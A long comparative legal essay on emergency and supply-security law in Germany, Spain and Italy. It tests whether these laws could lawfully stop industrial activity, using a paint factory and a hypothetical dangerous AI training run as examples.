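# Emergency Powers in Germany, Spain and Italy as Legal Grounds for Halting Industrial Activity

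## What a halt order does and which rights it touches

Emergency powers are legal powers that a state can use against dangers its ordinary law cannot deal with, such as war, insurrection, epidemics or large accidents. They let a government act faster or restrict people's rights more than it usually can. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has contained detailed emergency rules since 1968, centred on armed attack. Spain's Constitution of 1978 provides for three states of emergency, called alarm, exception and siege, which the government or parliament can declare. Italy has no comparable list, and its governments respond to most crises with decree-laws. The cabinet adopts these in urgent cases, and they have the force of statute but lapse unless parliament converts them into law within 60 days.

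In 2011 German authorities ordered older nuclear reactors off the grid, and in the spring of 2020 Spain and Italy closed large parts of their economies in response to COVID-19. The Italian government also used decree-laws to keep the Ilva steelworks in Taranto, southern Italy, running after judges moved to close parts of it. Not all of these measures rested on an emergency power in the strict sense, since ordinary statutes on plant safety or pollution also let authorities stop dangerous work.

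A halt order is a binding act of the state that requires a company to stop an activity, temporarily or permanently. It can be a statute, a decree, a minister's order or a letter from a local regulator.

### What the order must contain

Suppose inspectors find solvent in a town's drinking-water wells and want a paint factory uphill to stop production. An order that reads only "close the factory" would probably fail in practice, because it leaves out nearly everything the staff need to know.

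The authority has to address the order to the plant's operator, who may be a tenant rather than the landowner, because only the operator can shut the valves. It also has to describe the activity carefully. An order against "all operations" would stop the pumps that keep polluted water from spreading, and one against "solvent production in hall 2" would let the operator continue in hall 3. The halt can last until a fixed date or until a condition is met, such as a passed inspection. If it has no end, it amounts to a closure and needs a much stronger justification.

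Few industrial processes can stop at once, so a workable halt order permits, and may even require, the work needed to shut down safely. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and somebody has to cool it. A blast furnace that goes cold with iron inside may never run again. A paint factory has to empty its tanks. The order also forbids the operator to restart early or move the same production to another site. It empowers officials to enforce these terms through inspections, seals on machines, fines and, as a last resort, the police.

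Each of these elements needs a legal basis. A power to seal premises does not automatically include a power to forbid the same work elsewhere, and a company's lawyers will look for such gaps.

### Restriction, suspension and proportionality

A restriction limits a right but leaves it and its guarantees in force. The paint company must stop production, but it keeps its right to run a business and can ask a court whether the state has gone too far. A suspension formally removes a right's effect for a while, and is allowed only in emergencies that the constitution names. If Spain suspends freedom of assembly under a state of exception, the organiser of a march can no longer rely on that freedom against a ban.

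In 2024, the Spanish Constitutional Court dropped the broader test of suspension it had applied to the COVID-19 lockdown in 2021. It now defines suspension as a formal cessation of a right and its guarantees (Garrido López, 2026). Some legal protection remains even under a suspension. Organic Law 4/1981, which governs Spain's three emergency states, allows court challenges to administrative acts in all three (BOE, 1981). It also entitles people to compensation for direct damage from emergency measures, provided they were not responsible for the acts that caused it. That condition would presumably exclude a paint company whose own tank had leaked.

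Where the right remains in force, the main legal test is proportionality. A court asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable and necessary for that aim, and whether it does more harm than good. Protecting drinking water is a legitimate aim. Stopping production is suitable only if production causes the leak, so the order fails if the solvent comes from an old landfill next door. It is necessary only if no milder measure would work equally well. If one of six tanks leaks and a crew can empty it in two days, closing the whole factory for six months goes too far. But as long as the inspectors do not know which tank is leaking, a complete stop for a few days may be the mildest measure that works. In weighing harm against good, a court would hardly find that a trace of solvent far below any harmful dose justifies sending 400 people home.

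An order that passes the test in its first week may fail it in the third month, once the inspectors know more.

### The rights of companies

A company in Germany would invoke Articles 12 and 14 of the Basic Law. In the Constitute Project's English text, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, Article 12 gives "all Germans" the right to choose their occupation but allows the practice of an occupation to be regulated by or under a statute. Article 14 guarantees property, leaves its content and limits to the legislature, and adds that property "entails obligations". Article 19 extends basic rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right permits, so a German subsidiary of an American firm can rely on Articles 12 and 14, although its American parent cannot, on the wording of Article 19.

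Article 19 also requires a law that restricts a basic right to apply generally and not just to a single case, so a halt order would probably rest on a general statute that an authority applies to a named plant. No law may affect the essence of the right, and anyone whose rights a public authority violates can go to court.

In Spain the corresponding provisions are Article 38 on free enterprise and Article 33 on private property. According to BOE's *The Spanish Constitution* (1978), property has a "social function" that shapes its content, and only a law that respects the essential content of these rights may regulate them. Article 55 is probably the most important provision for a halt order. It lists the rights that the state may suspend under a state of exception or siege (the English version calls the state of exception a "state of emergency"), including personal liberty, the inviolability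 of the home, freedom of movement, expression and assembly, and the right to strike. The list omits Articles 33 and 38, so Spain can restrict a company's economic rights but cannot suspend them, however grave the emergency.

A company cannot defend its rights to property and enterprise through the *recurso de amparo*, an individual's direct appeal to the Constitutional Court. If it relies on these two rights alone, it has to argue its case in the ordinary courts.

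The Italian constitution is more openly conditional. Article 41, in the Chamber of Deputies' *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy* (2023), makes private economic enterprise free but forbids conducting it against "social utility" or in ways that harm health, the environment, safety, liberty or human dignity. The National Law Review explains that health and the environment were added recently, by an amendment that entered into force on 9 March 2022, according to WIPO Lex's *Constitution of the Republic of Italy* (2022). Article 42 protects private property within limits set by statute to secure its social function. An Italian authority that stops a polluting plant can therefore argue that it is enforcing a limit built into the freedom of enterprise.

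That argument does not give the authority unlimited discretion. According to Milazzo (2020), Italian courts require emergency measures to be temporary, to strike a reasonable and proportionate balance between constitutional interests, and to respect the matters that the Constitution reserves to statute. Where the measures restrict the powers of regions and municipalities, the state must also cooperate with them in good faith.

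All three constitutions guarantee compensation for expropriation. A halt order normally lets the company keep its machines but forbids it to use them, so it will usually count as a limit on use, to which this guarantee does not automatically apply. A long halt can still cost the owner as much as a seizure.

### Why the three systems differ

The German rules are a reaction to Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919, which allowed the president to take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore public order and to revoke seven basic rights, including private property, in whole or in part. Weimar governments used it more than 250 times. Starski's *Germany*, a survey of the country's emergency law, describes the 1968 rules as a deliberate counter-model that is detailed, reflects distrust of the executive and adds few limits on basic rights. Some critics think the rules are so complex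 and narrow that they would be almost impossible to apply in a real crisis.

The drafters of Spain's 1978 Constitution were also moving away from a dictatorship. Franco's public order law of 1959 allowed a state of exception to be declared for both riots and natural disasters. A course handout from Sorbonne Université counts eleven declarations between 1956 and 1975, two of them under an older law of 1933. The Constitution named three separate emergency states but left the conditions for declaring each to a later statute. In that statute, parliament tied each state to a different kind of emergency. It could instead have treated the three as rising degrees of a single public-order crisis, as Cruz Villalon (1981) pointed out in *El nuevo derecho de excepción* when the statute appeared.

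Italy's constituent assembly debated the same problem in 1947 and ended without a general clause. The jurist Costantino Mortati wanted express rules on the state of siege, including limits and guarantees against abuse. Egidio Tosato thought them unnecessary because a government that resorted to such measures would be acting against the law and would have to answer for the consequences. In October the assembly discussed a draft article that would have allowed the state to limit or suspend civil liberties in war or under a state of siege, provided that parliament met at once to approve or reject the measures. The draft became entangled in the debate on government decrees and never came to a vote. De Vergottini (2025), in *Mortati e l'indirizzo di governo nelle emergenze*, attributes the assembly's caution to the experience of Fascism and the fate of Weimar's Article 48. Italy therefore wrote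 almost nothing about internal emergencies, whereas Germany responded to the same article with extensive rules.

The Italian text kept only Article 77 on decree-laws and Article 78, under which parliament declares a state of war and confers "the required powers" on the government. Italian lawyers still disagree about whether these articles are enough. During the pandemic, an article in Just Security called for an Italian emergency constitution. Ridolfi (2024), in *Costituzionalizzare l'emergenza?*, prefers to leave the text unchanged, arguing that the populist drift of Italian politics makes this a bad time to write an emergency constitution.

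### The test case: an AI training run

None of the three constitutions was written with software in mind, so a private technology project is a useful test of how far their old categories stretch. In the example used here, a company with its seat in the country concerned is training a large AI model. Training passes huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while a program adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The company leases space and computing power from a data centre operator whose other customers include banks and public offices. The system regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model. Anyone with a copy, the training software and data, and enough chips can continue the training somewhere else.

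Safe shutdown, the hard part at the paint factory, is fairly easy here because engineers can stop the run within minutes and lose little. The hard part here is enforcing the ban on moving the work, since someone can send a copy of the model abroad over an ordinary data line. The order must also be addressed to both the developer, who controls the model, and the operator, who controls the electricity. If the operator simply cuts the power to the building, the banks will be cut off too.

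Both companies can invoke the economic rights set out above. The developer might also invoke freedom of research under Article 5 of the Basic Law in Germany or Article 33 of the Constitution in Italy, or the right to scientific and technical creation under Article 20 of the Constitution in Spain. That right is also not among those Spain may suspend. It is an open question how far these guarantees cover commercial model training.

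The case comes in three versions.

- In case A there is a credible risk but no harm so far. Government experts have tested the unfinished model and conclude that the finished one could break into the control systems of power grids. The company disputes their findings.
- In case B harm to essential services is under way. Copies of the unfinished model are already disrupting hospitals and electricity suppliers, and each new version from the training run makes the attacks more effective.
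- In case C there is a link to an armed attack. A foreign state is attacking the country with military force, or is about to, and its forces depend on the model that the company is training, whether or not the company knows it.

Whether a government could lawfully stop the run depends on the power it chooses, and for every such power a lawyer would have to answer five questions:

1. Trigger: what facts must exist, and does a risk suffice or must harm have begun?
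2. Decision-maker: who may act, and does parliament have to agree before or afterwards?
3. Permitted measures: what may the authority order a company to do, and does that include a ban on restarting the work or moving it?
4. Time limit: when does the power or the order lapse, and who can extend it?
5. Review: which court can examine the order, how quickly can it lift it, and can the company claim compensation?

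## Germany's 1968 emergency constitution

The Basic Law of 1949 had no rules for war. West Germany was still under occupation, and the constitutional lawyer Kai von Lewinski argues that the Basic Law's drafters had no reason, and probably no power, to provide for an attack from outside. Under the Occupation Statute of the same year, the United States, Britain and France could take back full governmental authority if they thought this essential for security or for the democratic order. A later treaty let them keep emergency powers only to protect their troops in Germany, and only until German authorities had comparable powers under German law.

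Governments in Bonn therefore had a strong reason to want an emergency law of their own. It took them four drafts, as Hillgruber (2021) recounts in *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*. Interior minister Gerhard Schröder's draft of 1960 covered all emergencies in a few lines. It would have let the government issue decrees with the force of statute and restrict freedom of expression, assembly, association, movement and occupation more than usual. It was potentially as broad as Weimar's Article 48, and every group in the Bundestag, the elected federal parliament, rejected it. The draft of 1962 separated external danger, internal danger and disasters, and created a small emergency parliament. A Bundestag committee spent 38 sessions improving that draft, but in 1965 the Social Democrats (SPD) withheld the votes it needed for a two-thirds majority. By 1967 the SPD was governing with the Christian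 Democrats (CDU/CSU), and the new draft no longer allowed the government to legislate by decree at all.

The protests still grew. Trade unions feared for the right to strike, and students compared the bill with the Enabling Act of 1933, which gave Hitler the power to legislate. In 1966 East Germany had published secret emergency decrees that the interior ministry in Bonn had ready, though it did not yet have the power to issue them, and the West German government refused to disclose the rest. On 11 May 1968 protesters marched on Bonn. Four days later Lenz (1968), a CDU member of the Bundestag's judiciary committee, answered them in a Bundestag speech, *In Support of the Emergency Laws*. He argued that if the bill failed, a government would still take precautions in an emergency, but without a legal foundation and without anyone knowing in advance what they would be. He also promised that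 limits on property and on the choice of occupation would stay beyond the "unilateral reach" of the government.

The Bundestag passed the 17th amendment to the Basic Law on 30 May 1968 with the necessary two-thirds majority. The Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states (Länder) vote, approved it unanimously in June. The Allied rights lapsed when the amendment entered into force.

Ulrich K. Preuß, a constitutional lawyer who had protested against the laws as a student, later called them "relatively harmless" and gave the protesters part of the credit for this. Hillgruber, who is openly hostile to the protest movement, credits parliament and above all the SPD. But he also reports that parliament reassured the unions by adding a clause to the final text that protects strikes over pay and working conditions against emergency measures, so outside pressure seems to have influenced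 at least that provision.

### The state of defence

*Regelungen zum Staatsnotstand in Deutschland* (2023), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists six kinds of emergency in the Basic Law. The gravest is the state of defence, which Article 115a defines as an attack on the federal territory with armed force, or the imminent threat of one. According to legal commentaries cited in a second paper from the service, *Das Notstandsrecht im Lichte des Krieges in der Ukraine* (2023), the attack must be serious enough to destabilise the state and endanger its existence, and a threatened attack must be almost certain.

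Only the federal government can start the procedure. The Bundestag must then agree by two-thirds of the votes cast, and the votes in favour must also be a majority of all its members. The present Bundestag has 630 seats, so if only 450 members voted, 300 votes in favour would be two-thirds but still short of the required 316. The Bundesrat must also consent, by a simple majority. The Federal President then promulgates the decision.

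The Basic Law provides for a Joint Committee of 48 people in case an enemy prevents the Bundestag from meeting. *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) describes the committee in detail. The Bundestag sends 32 members in proportion to the strength of its parliamentary groups, and each of the 16 Länder sends one member of the Bundesrat, who votes without instructions. Members of the federal government may not sit on the committee. It also exists in peacetime, when the government must inform it of plans for a state of defence. If the situation leaves no room for delay and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the committee can declare the state of defence with the same double majority. If an attack makes even that impossible, the Basic Law treats the declaration as made at the moment the attack began.

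The committee needs another two-thirds vote before it can take the place of both chambers and pass statutes. It cannot amend or suspend any part of the Basic Law, and it loses that role as soon as the Bundestag can meet with a quorum.

Most of the measures permitted in a state of defence concern how the state organises itself. Command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor. The federal parliament can legislate on subjects that normally belong to the Länder, such as policing, provided the Bundesrat consents. The federal government can give instructions to Land governments and, if it considers the matter urgent, directly to their authorities. Urgent government bills also move faster, because the two chambers debate them together instead of one after the other, without the usual option of a mediation committee.

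Articles 115a to 115l contain no power to close a factory or a data centre. The provision closest to a company's interests is Article 115c, which allows a federal statute to settle compensation for expropriation provisionally. A halt order would need another statute, either an existing emergency law, which the state of defence activates automatically, or a new one. In case C, with a foreign army attacking, the two chambers could quickly pass an act that lets a minister stop large training runs. Articles 12 and 14 would still apply, so the company could argue that the order was disproportionate, though probably with little hope of success while the attack lasted.

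The state of defence has no expiry date. The Bundestag can end it at any time with the Bundesrat's consent, and must do so without delay once the conditions for it no longer exist. The Bundesrat can force the Bundestag to vote on ending it. While it lasts, nobody may dissolve the Bundestag, and a term due to expire continues until six months after the state of defence ends. Statutes passed by the Joint Committee lapse by the end of the same six months at the latest.

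The Federal Constitutional Court keeps working throughout, and Article 115g forbids any interference with its position or tasks. The Joint Committee may change the statute governing the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary for it to keep functioning. No comparable article protects the other courts. They keep their jurisdiction, but if war forces a court to stop work, its civil and administrative cases pause. A company challenging a halt order there would then have to obey it until the court resumed work.

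### The three keys of Article 80a

Since the 1960s Germany has had a group of statutes, known there as "drawer laws", that are in force but have no effect on citizens or companies until parliament or the government activates them. The economic ones let the state direct production, supply and transport for defence purposes. A state of defence activates all the drawer laws at once, and Article 80a provides three ways to activate them earlier.

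The first way to activate the emergency powers is to declare a state of tension, which the Basic Law does not define. According to the commentaries that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste cite, it requires a serious international conflict, a considerable probability of an armed attack on the federal territory, and a need to raise the country's readiness to defend itself. A latent threat like that of the Cold War is not enough. The Bundestag alone decides, by two-thirds of the votes cast, and on the prevailing view either the government or the Bundestag can propose the declaration. The declaration makes all the statutes that depend on a state of tension applicable. It also allows soldiers to direct traffic and guard civilian sites, as far as their defence mission requires.

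The Bundestag can also activate selected provisions of the drawer laws by special approval, which normally needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Article 80a requires two-thirds only for compulsory civilian work for defence purposes and for bans on leaving a job. An order to a company to stop production is neither, so if one of the drawer laws permits such an order, a simple majority could make it available.

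Legal writers disagree about how serious the situation must be for special approval. Older writers demanded the same conditions as for a state of tension, while a somewhat milder conflict is enough according to most recent commentaries. Writers also disagree about whether the Bundestag could approve one provision after another until it had released them all. That would produce the effects of a state of tension without a two-thirds majority, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have required that majority if parliament could avoid it this way.

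The alliance clause is the third way to activate the emergency laws and the only one that the government can use without a vote in the Bundestag. It requires a decision by an international body under a defence treaty, in practice the NATO Council, and the consent of the German cabinet. When the Council confirmed in October 2001 that the attacks of 11 September had triggered the alliance's mutual defence clause, Germany did not activate its emergency laws. A majority of the Bundestag's members can later demand an end to the measures. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste argue that particularly severe provisions, such as restrictions of basic rights, still need one of the two forms of activation that require a Bundestag vote. If those provisions include limits on property and occupational freedom, the alliance clause would be a poor basis for a halt order.

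None of the triggers for the emergency statutes has a time limit, but the Bundestag can demand at any time that the government lift measures taken after a declaration of tension or a special approval. Judicial review of the declaration itself would be weak, because the Constitutional Court would probably accept the Bundestag's forecast of the crisis and check only for abuse. A company that receives an individual order can still ask a court whether the activated statute covers the order and whether the order is proportionate.

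### Internal emergencies and disasters

The remaining provisions deal with dangers inside the country. They look more useful for an industrial accident or a technological failure, since none requires a foreign enemy.

- Article 35(2) lets a Land ask for federal police when its own cannot cope, for example at a very large demonstration. After a natural disaster or a particularly serious accident it can also ask for soldiers and for police from other Länder.
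- Article 35(3) applies when such a disaster or accident endangers more than one Land. The federal government can then tell Land governments to lend each other police, and can send federal police and soldiers to support them.
- Article 91 covers an imminent danger to the existence or the free democratic order of the Federation or a Land, such as a coup. A Land can call for help. If it is unwilling or unable to fight the danger, the federal government can take command of its police, and if the danger extends to several Länder it can instruct their governments.
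- Article 87a(4) adds soldiers when the police are not enough in such a crisis. They may protect civilian property and fight organised insurgents who carry military weapons.

The federal government can act under Articles 35(3), 87a(4) and 91 without a prior parliamentary vote. The Bundesrat can end measures under Articles 35(3) and 91 at any time, and either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can order an end to a military deployment under Article 87a(4).

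These articles transfer police, soldiers and the right to give instructions between levels of government. Starski notes that internal emergencies change only administrative and police powers, with no special procedure for making laws, and that freedom of movement is the only basic right that can be limited further.

Terrorist attacks can count as serious accidents under Article 35, so the sabotage by software in case B might count too. If it affected several Länder, the federal government could send soldiers with generators to the hospitals. But the article does not entitle the soldiers or the minister who sent them to order the developer to stop the training run. Article 91 goes a little further, since the federal government could instruct a reluctant Land to use its own police powers against the data centre. The instruction cannot create those powers, so the Land must already have them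 under ordinary law, and the company would challenge the order in the same way as outside an emergency.

Article 81, which dates from 1949, deals with political deadlock. If a chancellor has lost a vote of confidence and the Bundestag then rejects a bill that the government calls urgent, the Federal President can declare a legislative emergency at the government's request and with the Bundesrat's consent. The bill can then become law without the Bundestag's approval. The procedure is available for six months, and only once in a chancellor's term. It could in theory produce a statute against a dangerous technology, but only if the government has lost its majority, however serious the danger.

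### Technological danger and the external triggers

Case A does not meet Article 115a, because nobody is attacking the federal territory or about to do so. The state of tension looks more promising because it has no definition. Starski reports a continuing debate about whether to detach it from conflicts between states, but the prevailing view still treats it as a preliminary stage of the state of defence and so requires a conflict that may end in an armed attack. Two-thirds of the Bundestag could declare a state of tension anyway and rely on the court's restraint. But declaring one without a foreign adversary, over software that a domestic company is still building, would be close to the abuse that the court does check for.

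In case B the harm is real, and a defender of the halt order might argue that "armed force" has to include software. Parliament was thinking of tanks and missiles when it wrote these words in 1968. On the defender's argument, however, if malicious code can black out the country and kill patients in intensive care, it should count as armed force because of the damage it does, regardless of the type of weapon. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack can trigger its mutual defence clause. The intensity threshold in the German commentaries also depends on the effect on the state, and code could in principle produce the required effect.

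The opposing argument is that the trigger should be read narrowly, because declaring a state of defence postpones elections and shifts power to the federal government. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste stress that the words "armed attack" bind parliament and leave it less room for judgement than it has when declaring a state of tension.

The argument from cyberattacks is probably right for an extreme case, such as a foreign state cutting off electricity nationwide for weeks and causing many deaths. It is much weaker in case B. Disrupting hospitals and power suppliers is grave, but it does not necessarily endanger the existence of the state. It is also unclear who is running the copies. If a criminal gang in Germany is running them, or nobody controls them, there is no attack from outside. If a foreign government is behind them, the German government would need enough evidence to persuade two-thirds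 of the Bundestag, and tracing a cyberattack can take weeks. The argument is unnecessary in case C, because the military attack satisfies the trigger whether or not the enemy uses AI.

### The debate on declaring a state of tension

By February 2023, when the Wissenschaftliche Dienste finished their paper on the war in Ukraine, Germany had never declared a state of defence or a state of tension, the Bundestag had never given a special approval, and no court had ruled on the subject. Lawyers were still discussing both states as future possibilities in November 2026.

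Nevertheless, in the autumn of 2025, after drones had appeared over airports and military sites, the CDU defence politician Roderich Kiesewetter proposed that Germany declare its first state of tension. One attraction was that soldiers could then protect civilian sites under Article 87a(3). In August 2026, after an attempted attack at Leipzig/Halle airport, he made the smaller demand that the government consult NATO, according to n-tv's *Kiesewetter fordert wegen Drohnen-Vorfalls Nato-Konsultationen* (2026). The Bundestag's *Konsequenzen aus Anschlagversuch am Flughafen Leipzig/Halle* (2026) reports that the government said in October it had spoken to its allies and had not needed formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty.

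Other politicians would rather widen the powers that apply without a declaration. Daniel Günther, the CDU premier of Schleswig-Holstein, wants to use the armed forces against drones at home because it is hardly possible to tell whether a drone is an external or an internal threat. He is considering amending the Basic Law to allow this, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026) reports. A government bill of October 2026 would make it easier to call up reservists outside a state of tension or defence, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Reserve der Bundeswehr stärken* (2026). By contrast, the government's planned reform of the intelligence services ties some powers to the four external emergencies. In *Nicht genug und doch zu viel*, Frau and Näther (2026) consider this link poorly designed.

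The two-thirds majority has itself become a problem, because the far-right AfD and the Left party together won 216 of the 630 seats in the February 2025 election, slightly more than a third. If both voted no with all members present, the Bundestag could approve neither a state of tension nor a state of defence. In *Der Verteidigungsfall und sein Vorhof*, Graf von Kielmansegg (2026) calls the danger of such a blockade legally and politically unresolved and suggests that banning a party could be part of the answer. Special approval by simple majority would avoid most of the difficulty, and in an earlier commentary he took the view that the Bundestag may release all the drawer laws this way.

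A government asking for any of these votes would also have to decide how much to tell parliament. Gräber (2026) points out in *Geheimhaltung braucht Kontrolle* that a graver threat strengthens both the reasons for secrecy and the need for parliamentary control. In case C, the evidence that an enemy depends on the company's model would probably come from the intelligence services, and members of the Bundestag might have to vote without seeing much of it.

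## Germany's economic security statutes

The Economic Security Act (*Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz*) has the widest reach into private industry of the drawer laws, which can be used once the Bundestag has declared a state of tension or given special approval. Parliament passed it in 1965, and the version in use is based on a new edition of October 1968, a few months after the emergency constitution. The act empowers the federal government and individual ministries to issue ordinances (binding rules made by the executive). An authority can then send an order to a particular firm under these ordinances, but not directly under the act.

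### What the act permits

Every ordinance must serve one purpose, supplying the goods and services needed for defence. This covers civilian as well as military needs, so a hospital generator qualifies as much as one for a barracks.

The government may regulate almost the whole economy for that purpose. *Die Rolle der Wirtschaft im Verteidigungsfall* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian business association vbw, explains that the state can decide which goods a factory makes, how much raw material and energy it receives, and what it must keep in stock. The state can also regulate banking and stock exchange business and temporarily close banks and exchanges.

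The state may intervene only if supply is in danger and market measures are inadequate. For example, it may not commandeer trucks if the army can buy enough of them by paying more. Any intervention must be limited to what is indispensable and interfere as little as possible with companies' freedom and overall economic performance.

A company can challenge an order in an administrative court but cannot appeal the ruling. It could still bring a constitutional complaint. Companies are entitled to compensation at the customary rate, and the act also provides for payments in cases of hardship.

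### The ordinance of 2004 and its priority contracts

In August 2004, the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2004) published the general ordinance under the act, which replaced four older ordinances. The ordinance covers industrial goods, machinery and other means of production, and repair and construction work. Its main instrument is the priority contract, under which a company must serve one customer before all others.

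Suppose a firm builds diesel generators and owes twenty of them to a hotel chain. A hospital now needs five at once. The ordinance gives it the following route:

1. The hospital asks the responsible authority for permission to claim priority. Public bodies can apply, and so can private organisations with tasks vital to life or defence.
2. It orders the generators at the usual price and promises to declare priority if the firm accepts. From then on the firm may not sell the five generators to anybody else.
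3. If the firm accepts, it has to deliver to the hospital first. It is not liable to the hotels for the delay, and the hospital pays any extra costs. If the firm needs engines to finish the job, it can pass the priority on to the engine maker.
4. If the firm refuses, it must give reasons. The ban on selling the generators elsewhere normally ends after four working days, but the hospital can ask the district authority to impose the delivery. An order in the hospital's favour counts as an offer by the firm, and if the hospital accepts it and declares priority, the result is again a priority contract. Without that declaration the order ranks behind the firm's existing priority contracts, unless the authority decides otherwise.

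The district authority can require a company to deliver, produce or repair goods, and to use its machines in a particular way, move them or hand them over. It can also forbid a company to do any of these things, which is the closest the ordinance comes to a halt order. The authority must make these orders enforceable at once, so a lawsuit does not delay them. Disobeying one, even through negligence, is an offence under the Economic Offences Act of 1954.

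The federal economics ministry can go further and ration goods by limiting their sale, purchase or use. A company may then use the rationed goods only under a priority contract, an official order or a permit.

All this is inactive in peacetime. Even after activation in one of the ways Article 80a allows, the ordinance applies only if, and to the extent that, the economics ministry puts it into effect by another ordinance. The only exception is a clause that lets Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg decide which of their offices would be responsible.

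### The sister statutes

Several other acts govern particular sectors. Some apply only in an external emergency, while others also apply after a natural disaster or sabotage. The table is based on vbw's account.

| Statute | Trigger | What companies may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Food Security and Precaution Act | The government declares a supply crisis because essential food supplies are seriously at risk in large parts of the country, in war or peace | Follow orders on producing and selling food; observe bans and rationing |
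| Water Security Act | Precautions at any time; special operating rules in a state of defence | Dig wells for their own needs; follow rules on waterworks and water use |
| Transport Security Act | Defence purposes | Maintain railway lines and roads; keep vehicles available |
| Transport Services Act | The transport ministry or the federal government establishes a need | Carry people and goods; hand over vehicles |
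| Labour Security Act | State of tension or defence, or special approval by two-thirds | Give up workers to vital employers; in vital sectors, dismiss nobody without official consent |
| Post Security Act and Telecommunications Act | Serious disruption of services, for example through disaster, sabotage or terrorism | Serve hospitals, authorities and other privileged users first |
| Civil Protection Act | Protection of civilians from the effects of war | Release employees who serve as volunteer helpers |

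The Civil Protection Act gives no one a new power to shut down a dangerous plant, although its purpose is to protect people, homes and workplaces. It deals with non-military help such as rescue work, and vbw describes employers' duty under the Act as letting their staff take part.

### Can a supply law stop an activity?

In case C, where a foreign army is attacking and depends on the model, the German armed forces might need computing power themselves, for example to evaluate drone footage. The district authority could order the data centre operator to hand over chips or to use them for the army. The authority would have to treat the chips as goods or means of production, because the only services the ordinance lists are repairs, construction and technical installations, not renting out computing power. The economics ministry could also ration the chips and refuse permits for training large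 models.

Electricity falls under a separate ordinance of July 1976 on the distribution of electrical load. This ordinance also rests on the Economic Security Act, according to Bundesanzeiger's *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Elektrizitätslastverteilungs-Verordnung* (1976), the federal instruction for applying the ordinance. An authority that has to keep hospitals and arms factories running could presumably give a data centre less power, but banks in the same building would then need another electricity supply.

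Either measure could lawfully stop the training run, but neither is well suited to doing so. The army must need the chips, so if it needs only 2,000 of the 10,000 in the building, the developer keeps the other 8,000 and trains more slowly. The developer also receives compensation, and it gets the 2,000 chips back when the need ends. An order to surrender chips doesn't forbid the developer to send its saved copy of the model abroad and continue training there.

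An order that forbids the run because the model is dangerous has a different purpose. German administrative law ties an authority's discretion to the purpose of the power it is using, so an official who claimed a military need for the chips merely to stop the run would be acting unlawfully. The compensation rules also fit requisitioning better than a safety ban. Paying a firm the going rate makes sense when the army takes its generators, but would be odd when the firm is only being made to stop endangering the public.

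The government's original bill for the act, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Sicherstellung von Leistungen* (1963), expressly allowed ordinances on the "Stilllegung", or closure, of industrial businesses. The 2004 ordinance contains no such power. Even under the bill, closure had to serve the same purpose of securing supply. A minister could have closed a toy factory to free its workers and steel for more urgent production, but not to protect the public from poisonous toys.

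A defender of the halt order could reply that stopping the run does secure supply, because the act allows measures to prevent a threat to supply and a model that is disabling power stations is such a threat. If the enemy in case C is using the model against the German grid, a ban on training would maintain the electricity supply more effectively than any rationing. On this reading, it should not matter whether a shortage comes from too little coal or from hostile software.

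This is a serious argument, but it fits poorly with the rest of the act. The requirement to try market measures first presupposes a shortage that higher prices or new suppliers might cure. The act's powers concern the production, transport and distribution of goods. The *Wassersicherstellungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1965), the water statute from the same summer, names both the supply and the protection of the civilian population as its aims, so parliament could have written a broader purpose here if it had wanted one. A court might still accept the argument in wartime if the link to the grid were clear, but it would have much less reason to do so if the model only guided enemy missiles. In case A, the act is not available at all because nothing activates it.

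According to vbw, the Federal Requisition Act (*Bundesleistungsgesetz*) generally applies without a state of tension or defence, including to avert an imminent danger to the existence of the state or its free democratic order. Authorities can use it to demand movable property, the use of buildings, and work of all kinds. In an extreme version of case B, they might therefore be able to take the developer's chips without a vote in parliament. But a requisition must meet a need that the state cannot meet in another way, and a need to keep the chips from the developer is again different from a need to use them.

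The Requisition Act also has a gap for software. Chambers' *Out of the attic*, a briefing by the law firm Blomstein, points out that the Act refers to movable things, which in German civil law means physical objects. The state could demand a program on a USB stick, but probably not the same program in the cloud, and it could not demand data or AI as such. An authority might therefore obtain a hall full of chips while the developer kept the unfinished model.

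### The Energy Security Act in peacetime

The Energy Security Act (*Energiesicherungsgesetz*) applies when the energy supply is in immediate danger or already disrupted and market measures cannot fix the problem. The cause does not matter, so the act requires neither a military threat nor a declaration by the Bundestag. A 1974 Bundestag bill proposed it to replace a 1973 law that was about to expire.

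The government can then issue ordinances on the production, transport, storage, distribution and use of fuels and electricity, and on maximum prices. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's October 2022 text also mentions saving energy and reducing consumption. According to the table of contents of *EnSiG* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2025), challenging an individual order does not suspend it, and the act includes provisions on compensation and offences.

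In July 2022, when Germany feared a halt to Russian gas deliveries, parliament allowed the government to intervene earlier. Under the new section 30, the government may act to prevent an immediate danger to supply even before that danger exists. *Reichweite und Verfassungsmäßigkeit von § 30 Abs. 1 Energiesicherungsgesetz* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022) calls this a "pre-crisis situation". One example in the statute is a looming shortage of coal, gas or oil. For gas, it is enough that the economics ministry has declared the early-warning level of the national emergency plan. This level requires concrete, serious and reliable indications that an event may occur that would probably make the gas supply much worse. The ministry had declared it on 30 March 2022 and moved to the next level, the alarm level, on 23 June.

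Section 30 can be triggered earlier but grants weaker powers. It allows rules on saving energy, priority for fuel trains, and temporary exceptions from environmental rules for power plants and other installations. During the debate, the Bundestag mentioned a limit on office temperatures. Section 30 expressly excludes restrictions on motor vehicle use, such as a ban on Sunday driving, which the government may impose in a full supply crisis. A government would therefore have difficulty using section 30 to stop a whole industry.

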